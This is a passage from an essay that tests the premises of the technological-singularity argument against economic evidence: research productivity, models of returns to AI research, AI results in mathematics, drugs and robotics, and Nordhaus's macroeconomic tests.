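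Doubling the labour is probably too small a change to be informative. With equal weights in the formula above, it raises research effort by 47 per cent if σ is 2.58 and by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, and a manager estimating the effect could easily miss that difference. With ten times the labour, effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58 but only 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. Although a company can't hire ten times as many researchers for one experiment, it can run ten times as many AI systems.

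## Do problems get harder faster than ability grows?

Premise 3 of the singularity argument is that problems do not get harder as fast as ability grows. Economists have studied whether this holds for human research, and computer chips are one of their best-documented cases.

### What Moore's law cost

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

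growth rate of a technology = research productivity × number of researchers

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The economists count researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers, so the count also reflects what companies spend on laboratories and equipment.

Between 1971 and 2014 the density of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35 per cent a year (compounded continuously), or one doubling every two years. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year, halving roughly once a decade. An essay on this research in the magazine Asterisk gives similar results for other fields. Yields of major US crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold,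 depending on the crop. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s and productivity growth has slowed. A follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, found the same decline among firms in Germany and China.

The industry therefore sustained Moore's law by increasing its effort exponentially too. Anyone who extrapolates the trend has to explain where the next 18-fold increase in effort, and later ones, will come from.

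### Harder by which measure?

DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, thought it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. He was commenting on an earlier draft, in which the number of researchers rose 25-fold. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first. He was not surprised that it took 25 times as many researchers.

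The OECD describes the same dispute about crop yields. If a fixed number of researchers raises a field's yield by 1.5 units every year, starting from 100, the yield reaches about 150 after 33 years, and the annual gain falls from 1.5 to 1 per cent. Research productivity has then fallen by a third if it is measured in percentage growth, but has not changed if it is measured in units.

Percentages are the right measure for testing premise 3, because the singularity argument needs growth that is at least exponential. But DeLong has a point about the word "harder", since the extra difficulty matters only relative to the extra ability. A ratio of the two shows this better than either figure alone.

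| Technology | Growth in research effort | Growth in the technology | Doublings of the technology per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 3-million-fold | 5.2 |
| US crop yields, 1969–2009 | 6- to 24-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Both technologies had falling research productivity, yet chip research paid about 20 times as well as crop research by this measure. Research effort that grew in proportion to the technology would therefore have outrun the rising difficulty with chips, but not with crops. (The comparison is rough, since a doubling of yield and a doubling of density aren't the same kind of thing.)

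### Are ideas scarce, or is it the growth?

A different objection is that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, without observing ideas directly. If researchers bred excellent new seeds and farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate and research would look unproductive.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts ideas more directly, by linking firms' research spending to their patents. On average, patents per unit of research have risen, and firms with more patent growth still have more productivity growth, about as reliably as they used to. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined. According to Asterisk, which used an earlier version of the study, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by half since 1977, although the ratio varies too much to be sure that the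 rise is real. "Breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, have tripled per dollar of research. Asterisk blames the slower growth on markets in which more productive firms no longer outgrow less productive ones.

Patents are an imperfect measure of new ideas, since a firm can decide to patent more of what it finds. Still, the objection is a serious one for the figures on the whole economy. It has little effect on the chip figures, because transistor density doesn't depend on whether the best firms win customers. It also only partly helps the case for the singularity. If ideas are as easy to find as ever but lead to growth less readily, the problem is with premise 4, the spread of progress to the rest of the economy, instead of premise 3.

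### Research as an equation

People supplied the extra effort in the past, but AI might supply it from now on, and several economists have tried to work out what would follow. AI has improved rapidly for five years. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Whitfill model the feedback from AI to AI research to find out whether to expect an acceleration.

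Most of these models adapt one that Charles Jones, a co-author of the study of research productivity, published in 1995. Ord sets it out. Let A be the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant for how productive each one is. If every researcher always added the same percentage to technology, then

dA/dt = δLA

and a fixed staff would produce exponential growth for ever. Jones adds two penalties. One is for duplicated work: two teams may try the same thing, so doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed. L becomes L^λ, where λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. The other penalty is for harder ideas, because researchers find the easy ones first. A becomes A^(1−β), where β is above zero:

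dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Dividing by A, the level of technology, gives its growth rate, δL^λA^(−β), where L is the number of researchers. Each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 2^β unless more researchers make up for it. In Jones's account, the number of researchers grew enough to do so because better technology supported a larger population.

The chip figures imply a β of about 0.19 if duplication is ignored. If the industry had kept its staff at the 1971 level, density would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, and by then it would have been doubling every eight years.

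Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available, C, times the efficiency with which AI uses it. If A stands for that efficiency, then L = CA, and

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

with a growth rate of δC^λA^(λ−β). Efficiency has two opposite effects here. Doubling it doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With a fixed supply of chips, progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

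The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is 2, one doubling of effort doubles the workforce twice, which is more than the next round needs. When r is 0.5, it yields only half a doubling, which is too little for the next round. The table assumes no duplication and a first doubling that takes one year.

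| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 12 months |
| 2nd | 2 years | 1 year | 8.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 5th | 16 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| 10th | 512 years | 1 year | 16 days |
| All ten | 1,023 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years. With r at 0.5, efficiency rises in a straight line, which is far slower than an explosion but still has no ceiling. Jones's penalties don't require a limit like the one in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, or in a similar example from Walsh.

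Two further results of the equation make the threshold at 1 less dramatic than it sounds. If r is only slightly above 1, acceleration is very slow. At 1.07, each doubling takes about 4 per cent less time than the one before, and efficiency has to rise some 40,000-fold before the pace of progress doubles. If r is somewhat below 1, progress can still be fast as long as the supply of computing keeps growing, so premise 1 can make up for a moderate failure of premise 3. Efficiency then settles into exponential growth at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of computing. With r at 0.8 and computing growing by 49 per cent a year, the recent rate of improvement in price-performance, efficiency would rise almost fivefold a year.

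### Freshmen and Alec Radford

The equation treats AI labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a poor researcher can always replace a good one. Tadepalli thinks this implausible. The equation implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them needed. AI can do some and people must do the rest. AI can improve in "capability", the share of tasks it can do at all, and in "efficiency", how much work it gets out of a unit of computing on those tasks. He finds that an explosion with a fixed number of chips and staff requires both to improve fast enough.

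If only efficiency improves, the human tasks become the bottleneck. With the share of AI tasks written as α, and σ for how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, research can never exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people alone could do, even with unlimited AI labour. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which he borrows from a model of economic growth because nobody has measured it for AI research.

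| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

If AI's capability improves but nothing else does, AI may be able to do nearly everything, but the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing. The number of artificial researchers doesn't grow, and a fixed workforce can't maintain the pace of progress as new ideas get harder to find.

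Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both in natural logarithms. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in logarithms) and, from staff numbers at leading AI companies, that research effort grows 2.4-fold (0.86). This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

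Estimating the returns to capability takes more steps, because no one has a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli starts with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. On METR's tests it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He then uses the split of human working hours between short and long tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He counts only the 46 per cent of the rise in the horizon that comes from better software rather than more computing. His estimate of the capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

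### Just above one, or just below it?

Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion.

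The efficiency figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on how four estimates are weighted. Three are near 1 a year, and the fourth, which covers gains that don't depend on scale, is 0.09. Tadepalli reasonably gives half the weight to the estimate based on the prices of running models, because it is closest to the quantity used in his model. With equal weights, the efficiency returns would be 0.92, and the central estimate would fall on the other side of the threshold.

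The measure of research effort matters as much. If experiments count as an input alongside staff, effort has grown faster and the returns drop to 0.8. If effort instead means research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector, which grew by only about 23 per cent a year, the returns are above 4. Both measures are defensible, since leading companies depend on their own experiments and also borrow ideas from everyone else. The data also cover different periods, as the staff figures start in late 2022, while three of the four efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012.

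The capability estimate is further from the threshold, but its figure of 60 per cent comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks of an hour or more, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30 per cent of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks are also clearly scoped and automatically scored, unlike much real research.

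The model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing for their experiments, which may be the tighter limit and would make an explosion harder. Other simplifications make an explosion seem harder than it might be. The model treats an AI system with better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue as only a more efficient worker, and it assumes that some tasks always remain for people. If AI took over the research completely, the capability condition would no longer matter.

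Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from that point in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They assume that AI has already taken over AI research, so the outcome depends only on efficiency. Tadepalli lists their range for r, 1 to 4, alongside estimates by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

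| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

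Only one range lies wholly above 1, and none lies wholly below it. The estimates aren't independent, since three of them use computer vision data, but they rule out the extremes fairly well. Returns in AI software have not been as low as those for crop yields, which were far too low for runaway feedback, and they have probably not been as high as those for transistor density.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate capability from efficiency, but they want companies to measure directly how much faster research goes when AI gets better, instead of deducing the strength of the feedback from a detailed model of tasks, as Tadepalli does. This needs fewer assumptions and would give a more trustworthy answer, but most of the measurements don't exist yet. Tadepalli's method can already give an answer using past data.

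### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. It adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that such a system is "not inevitable". OpenAI also reports faster research. Each company chooses which statistics to publish, and Tadepalli notes that it isn't clear whether these are the ones that matter for predicting an intelligence explosion.

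Anthropic's index of automated research is the most useful of them. Anthropic staff sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spend working on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. The 26 per cent the company reported for August 2026 is therefore an estimate of capability in Tadepalli's sense, or close to it. The index does not directly measure efficiency, the condition that is more likely to fail.

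Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. If the automated share rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, the share left for people fell from 99 to 74 per cent. At that rate it halves about once a year, whereas Tadepalli's figures imply that it halves every 100 days. Using Anthropic's pace in his formula lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.95, which would make the case for capability as doubtful as the case for efficiency. Five months at one company is very little data, and Anthropic counts only work that AI does with high-level supervision, a stricter test than whether AI can do a task at all. But the comparison suggests that AI is improving on tidy test problems faster than it is automating real research.

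All these numbers are self-reported by companies with an interest in how advanced their systems appear, and even honest impressions can be wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, randomly deciding whether they could use AI on each. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools of 2026 are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to want outside measurements. Such measurements are hard to get. METR followed up with 57 programmers in late 2025, but reported that they were selective about which tasks they submitted and that their reports of time were unreliable.

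### Problems that double with every step

Walsh has another reason, from computer science, to think that problems will get harder faster than ability grows. For some problems, the work that any known method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each added element doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The table shows what such a machine could do if today's can just manage 50 elements.

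| How the work grows with size n | Largest problem for a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| n | 50,000 |
| n² | 1,581 |
| n³ | 500 |
| 2ⁿ | about 60 |
| n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) | 51 |

When the work needed to solve a problem grows as 2ⁿ, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in the size of the problems it can solve. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, a fixed budget could handle one more element every 1.7 years. Progress would be slower still on problems where the work grows as n!. Faster chips also can't solve problems that are beyond any conventional computer, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

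The mathematics is sound, but it concerns exact answers to the hardest possible cases, which useful work seldom needs. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Trying every order takes work that grows like n!, which is impractical for even 30 cities. Yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points, in a problem from chip making, and proved that no shorter one exists. They could do this because real problems have structure that a clever method can exploit. If a slightly longer route is acceptable, problems with millions of points can be solved.

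Walsh concedes much of this, noting that much of AI applies rules of thumb to problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he answers that rules of thumb have limits too, which mathematicians have proved for some problems. One such problem is to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a long list, where each condition holds if at least one of three different yes-or-no choices comes out right. Making every choice by coin flip satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad showed that no fast method can guarantee noticeably better results on every such list, even when all the conditions can be satisfied, unless a large class of problems that look intractable turns out to be easy. So even a superhuman machine will do some things badly.

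This doesn't show whether improving AI is one of them. The limits also apply to human brains, yet people have improved AI without solving its hardest cases exactly. If efficiency behaved like the number of elements in a 2ⁿ problem, each further unit would take twice the effort of the last, and r would soon have fallen towards zero. The measured values are nearer to 1. They cover only the range that researchers have explored, and the problem may get steeper beyond it, but computational complexity alone gives no reason to expect that soon.

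## Does progress in computing make hard things routine elsewhere?

Premise 4 of the singularity argument is that progress in computing spreads to other technologies, which then speed one another up. If that is true, problems that were hard a decade ago should be getting easier in fields far from the computer industry. This has happened very fast in mathematics. Medicine and robotics have gained much less so far, and the gains barely show in economy-wide figures.

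### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Epoch AI tests AI systems on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems whose hardest part, Tier 4, is at research level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and soon afterwards it solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved.

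These scores come from two versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems in June 2026. The technology blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of the models hardly changed. The old answer key had therefore probably been rejecting correct answers. But even if two fifths of the old answers were wrong, a perfect system would have scored nearly 60 per cent on the old version, so most of the climb from 5 per cent is real.

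OpenAI may have had an advantage because it paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, with their solutions. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved in two attempts were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see. This is some evidence that GPT-5 Pro did not rely on that access, but it is not direct evidence about Astra. Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scored 87.8 per cent in a table that the software company Vellum reproduces from OpenAI's announcement.

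AI systems have also begun to solve problems whose answers nobody knew. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine, the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the search took about 88 hours, and that writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17. Lean is a programming language in which a small program checks every step of a proof.

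On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If each family corresponds to one solved problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent, though OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

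Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean by the end of November. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error in one affected the other two. It revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. An advisory group of mathematicians whom OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

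OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from one AI agent answering one prompt. Lean can't verify this, because it checks whether a theorem is correct, not how it was found. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. The claim matters here because work in a field becomes routine only if correct results take little effort to produce.

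The most famous result came six weeks later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has some 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for any person to check, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Several independent checking programs accepted it. Reviewers also confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as Lean's standard library had already defined it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This rules out a common weakness of formal proofs, proving something easier than the claim in the title.

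The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #196*. The proof also implies a much weaker version of the hypothesis, which was one of the claims in OpenAI's October release, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's own argument for that claim was sound.

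In mathematics and software, unlike most other fields, a computer can test each attempt, so almost nothing is lost when one fails. Checking proofs used to be expensive because people had to translate them into Lean by hand. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that the cost of checking has recently fallen about ten-thousand-fold. He expects formal checking to spread to security policies and critical software, which are easier to formalise than new mathematics.

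Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics closely enough for the same jump to happen there. In both fields, a tireless system can find many results that people have missed. The comparison is fair for code that a computer can test in minutes, but it is weaker for ideas that only a large training run can test, and it doesn't hold for most of medicine.

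### Enzymes, drugs and Eroom's law

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The dispute is about credit, but it also affects what can be concluded about AI from the discovery. If the group's account is right, years of laboratory work supplied much of what Claude needed, just as the public archive of protein structures did for AlphaFold. OpenAI denied a similar complaint about Navier–Stokes from Alpöge and another mathematician, who were both working on the problem. Anyone could check that proof, though, without first deciding whose ideas it used.

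Drug development has a much longer record. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell and colleagues counted the new drugs that US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. From 1950 the number halved about every nine years, and by 2010 it had fallen roughly 80-fold. They called this trend "Eroom's law", from "Moore" spelled backwards.

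The decline happened while the tools improved. Chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many drug-like molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Scannell and colleagues suggested several reasons why this didn't lead to more drugs. A new drug has to improve on the effective older ones, many of which are now cheap. Regulators ask for more evidence of safety than they used to. Companies also put too much trust in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single target.

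A laboratory test of a drug is useful only if its results predict what happens in patients. In Scannell and Bosley's model, described in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), lowering the correlation between test results and patient outcomes by 0.1 can cancel out a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in the number of molecules tested. Cheap computing mostly increased the number of tests. If AI could better predict what a drug does in people, it would address the more serious problem, and even a modest improvement might help a great deal.

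Clinical results for AI-discovered drugs are encouraging but limited so far. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with the usual 40 to 65 per cent. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent passed, which is close to the usual rate. Only ten drugs had got that far, so the true figure could be from about 12 to 74 per cent.

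If AI raised the phase I success rate from 50 to 85 per cent and changed nothing else, companies would get 1.7 times as many drugs from the same number of candidates. That would undo about seven years of Eroom's law. The gain per dollar would be smaller, because more candidates would go on to the expensive later trials.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the best tests of the method, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the biological target and to design the molecule. Insilico took about 30 months to get from the target to the first trial. It announced the first results on whether the drug works about three years later, in November 2024, and published them in full in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. But the trial had only 71 patients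 in four groups, so the result needs confirming. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists designed with the help of physics simulations, is further along. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two large phase III trials.

Eroom's law seems to have stopped holding around 2010. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had begun to rise. They attributed this partly to better information about the causes of disease, some of it from cheap DNA sequencing, and partly to more work on rare diseases. Computing helped, but the recovery began before the current wave of AI and has been tiny compared with the earlier fall.

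### Robots have to practise in the real world

Driverless cars are the most advanced robots that the public can use. In 2005, a Stanford University car won a US military contest by driving itself 132 miles across the desert. In 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. By September 2025, it had reported 127 million miles without a human driver. Computing did make a hard thing routine, but it took two decades and happened only in certain cities. In an interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who thinks AI itself is advancing extremely fast, cites driverless taxis as a warning about deployment.

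There is little data for training robots to handle objects. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but hardly anyone had recorded the exact forces and movements of folding a shirt. For a public collection called DROID, released in 2024, 50 people spent a year steering robot arms by hand and produced about 350 hours of usable recordings.

Simulation can replace some of this practice. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand still finished the hardest scrambles only one time in five, because a simulation gets friction and contact slightly wrong. Methods have improved since then. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen before, after training in about 100 different places. But each new kind of work still takes a lot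 of practice in the physical world, in real time.

### When four fifths of the work is free

Simple arithmetic explains part of these differences between fields. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and a computer can do 80 days' worth of the work. If the computer does its part ten times faster than people did, the whole project goes 3.6 times faster. If it does its part a thousand times faster, the project goes just under five times faster. The other 20 days of work limit the speedup to five times, so making the computer faster soon makes little difference.

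Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. One reader raised it in a 2005 comment on John Quiggin's essay about the singularity, and another gave an example from his firm, which sold image-processing software to printers. Processors were supposed to double in speed every two years, but his customers' jobs took about ten years to get twice as fast because memory and disks lagged behind.

Software companies now show the same pattern with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. AI would produce this gap if coding made up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release and programmers now did it 2.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would then raise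 releases by only about 56 per cent. This estimate is rough because some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed, and the 180 per cent is an upper figure.

Believers in rapid progress reply that people can automate bottlenecks too. Once four fifths of a project takes no time, everyone has a strong reason to work on the remaining fifth. If machines take over half of that, the project goes ten times faster than at the start, and if they take over half of what is left, 20 times. Each further halving would double the speed again, and the last step would matter most. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) gives the example of aircraft crews, where output per pilot doubles when the crew shrinks from two pilots to one and becomes infinite when it shrinks from one to none.

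Some stubborn bottlenecks have been overcome. Companies that tested early HIV drugs had to wait until patients fell ill or died. In the 1990s regulators began to accept the amount of virus in the blood as evidence of whether a drug worked, and trials could produce results within months. But researchers first had to establish that the amount of virus predicted illness, which took long studies of patients. The work left at the end also tends to be the hardest to automate, so it is optimistic to expect each halving of the remaining work to take no longer than the one before.

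Nordhaus describes a model by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which machines take over old tasks while people invent new ones, such as writing code in a new programming language. He thinks that superintelligent machines would eventually automate tasks faster than people could invent them, because the machines would also automate the job of automating, but he calls this highly speculative. Bottlenecks are therefore a good argument against a sudden jump in every field at once, but weaker evidence against a gradual speed-up that continues for decades.

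### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), which he reposted in November 2026, Quiggin asked how cheap computing affects an economy. If computing power doubles every two years, the same money buys a thousand times as much after 20 years. People might use it to do the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case computing would shrink as a share of the economy and its progress would hardly matter. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, as they had in photography and music, and each industry would start to improve as fast as computing. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent.

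Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, ε, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the price falls to one thousandth, spending on computing is multiplied by

1,000^(ε − 1)

| Elasticity (ε) | Spending on computing after a thousandfold price fall |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | A quarter as much |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 4 times as much |
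| 1.5 | 32 times as much |

Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because ordinary growth of about 3 per cent a year continues only if ε stays very close to 1. He guessed that it was slightly above 1. He suggested that it might stay near 1 because most problems might eventually behave like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power.

His 20 years have now passed. Computing became more than a thousand times cheaper on some measures, and digital methods did take over more of shopping, advertising and entertainment. Yet US labour productivity grew by only about 1.5 to 2 per cent a year, which looks much more like the knife-edge than a general Moore's law.

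The AI boom looks different. Between early 2023 and late 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 15-fold, while the performance each dollar bought roughly tripled, so buyers got about 46 times as much computing. If lower prices alone explained the increase, the elasticity of demand would be above 3. But AI systems also became far more useful, so people would have bought more computing even at the old price, and much of the spending is a bet on future customers. The figures show that people now want much more computing, but they don't yet show that the rest of the economy will speed up.

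### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist Nordhaus used official statistics to test this question. He first examined whether spending moves towards goods that get cheaper quickly. If it does, the whole economy can end up growing as fast as its fastest industries. In US data on 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012, spending moved slightly away from such goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. However, a small group of digital and communications goods took a rising share of spending.

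A real singularity would have to come from how the economy produces things. In his model, output Y depends on labour and on information capital K, meaning computers and software, whose efficiency A rises by a fixed percentage each year. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is below 1, labour stays indispensable and better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, computers gradually do nearly everything, and

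Y = cAK

where c is a constant. If people invest a fixed share s of output in more computers, K grows at the rate sY/K, which equals scA. Because A grows exponentially, so does the growth rate. This is the double-exponential growth of Kurzweil's model.

In one simulation, efficiency improves by 10 per cent a year and σ is 1.25. The economy looks fairly normal for decades, but after about 70 years growth becomes extremely rapid. Wages also rise rapidly, although workers receive a shrinking share of output. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the economy accelerates in this model even though the pace of innovation never changes. This kind of economic singularity therefore doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

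Nordhaus then looked for signs that the US economy was on such a path, with data up to about 2015.

| What an approaching singularity would require | What he found |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | Unclear, σ is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
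| Capital grows ever faster than output | No, the ratio fell slowly |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Official statistics hide fast growth outside the computer industry | No |

William Nordhaus counted annual economic growth above 20 per cent as a singularity. In his simulation, this happens when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. If the trend since 2000 continued, it would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Computers and software would take more than a century to reach that share of total capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The *American Economic Journal* published a later version of his paper in 2021.

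More recent statistics fit a singularity slightly better. US labour productivity grew by somewhat over 2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than around 2000. Workers' share of business income fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Spending on data centres has probably also raised computers' share of total capital, which was falling when Nordhaus studied it.

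The tests are good at detecting a change that is well under way but give little early warning. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth stays modest for decades after the outcome is settled. His estimates of σ also apply to computers that helped people do their jobs. An AI system that could do an entire job would be a closer substitute for a worker, so σ might rise. The results are therefore strong evidence against an economic singularity before 2015 but only weak evidence against one that starts with the AI of the 2020s.

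### Which of Kurzweil's predictions came true?

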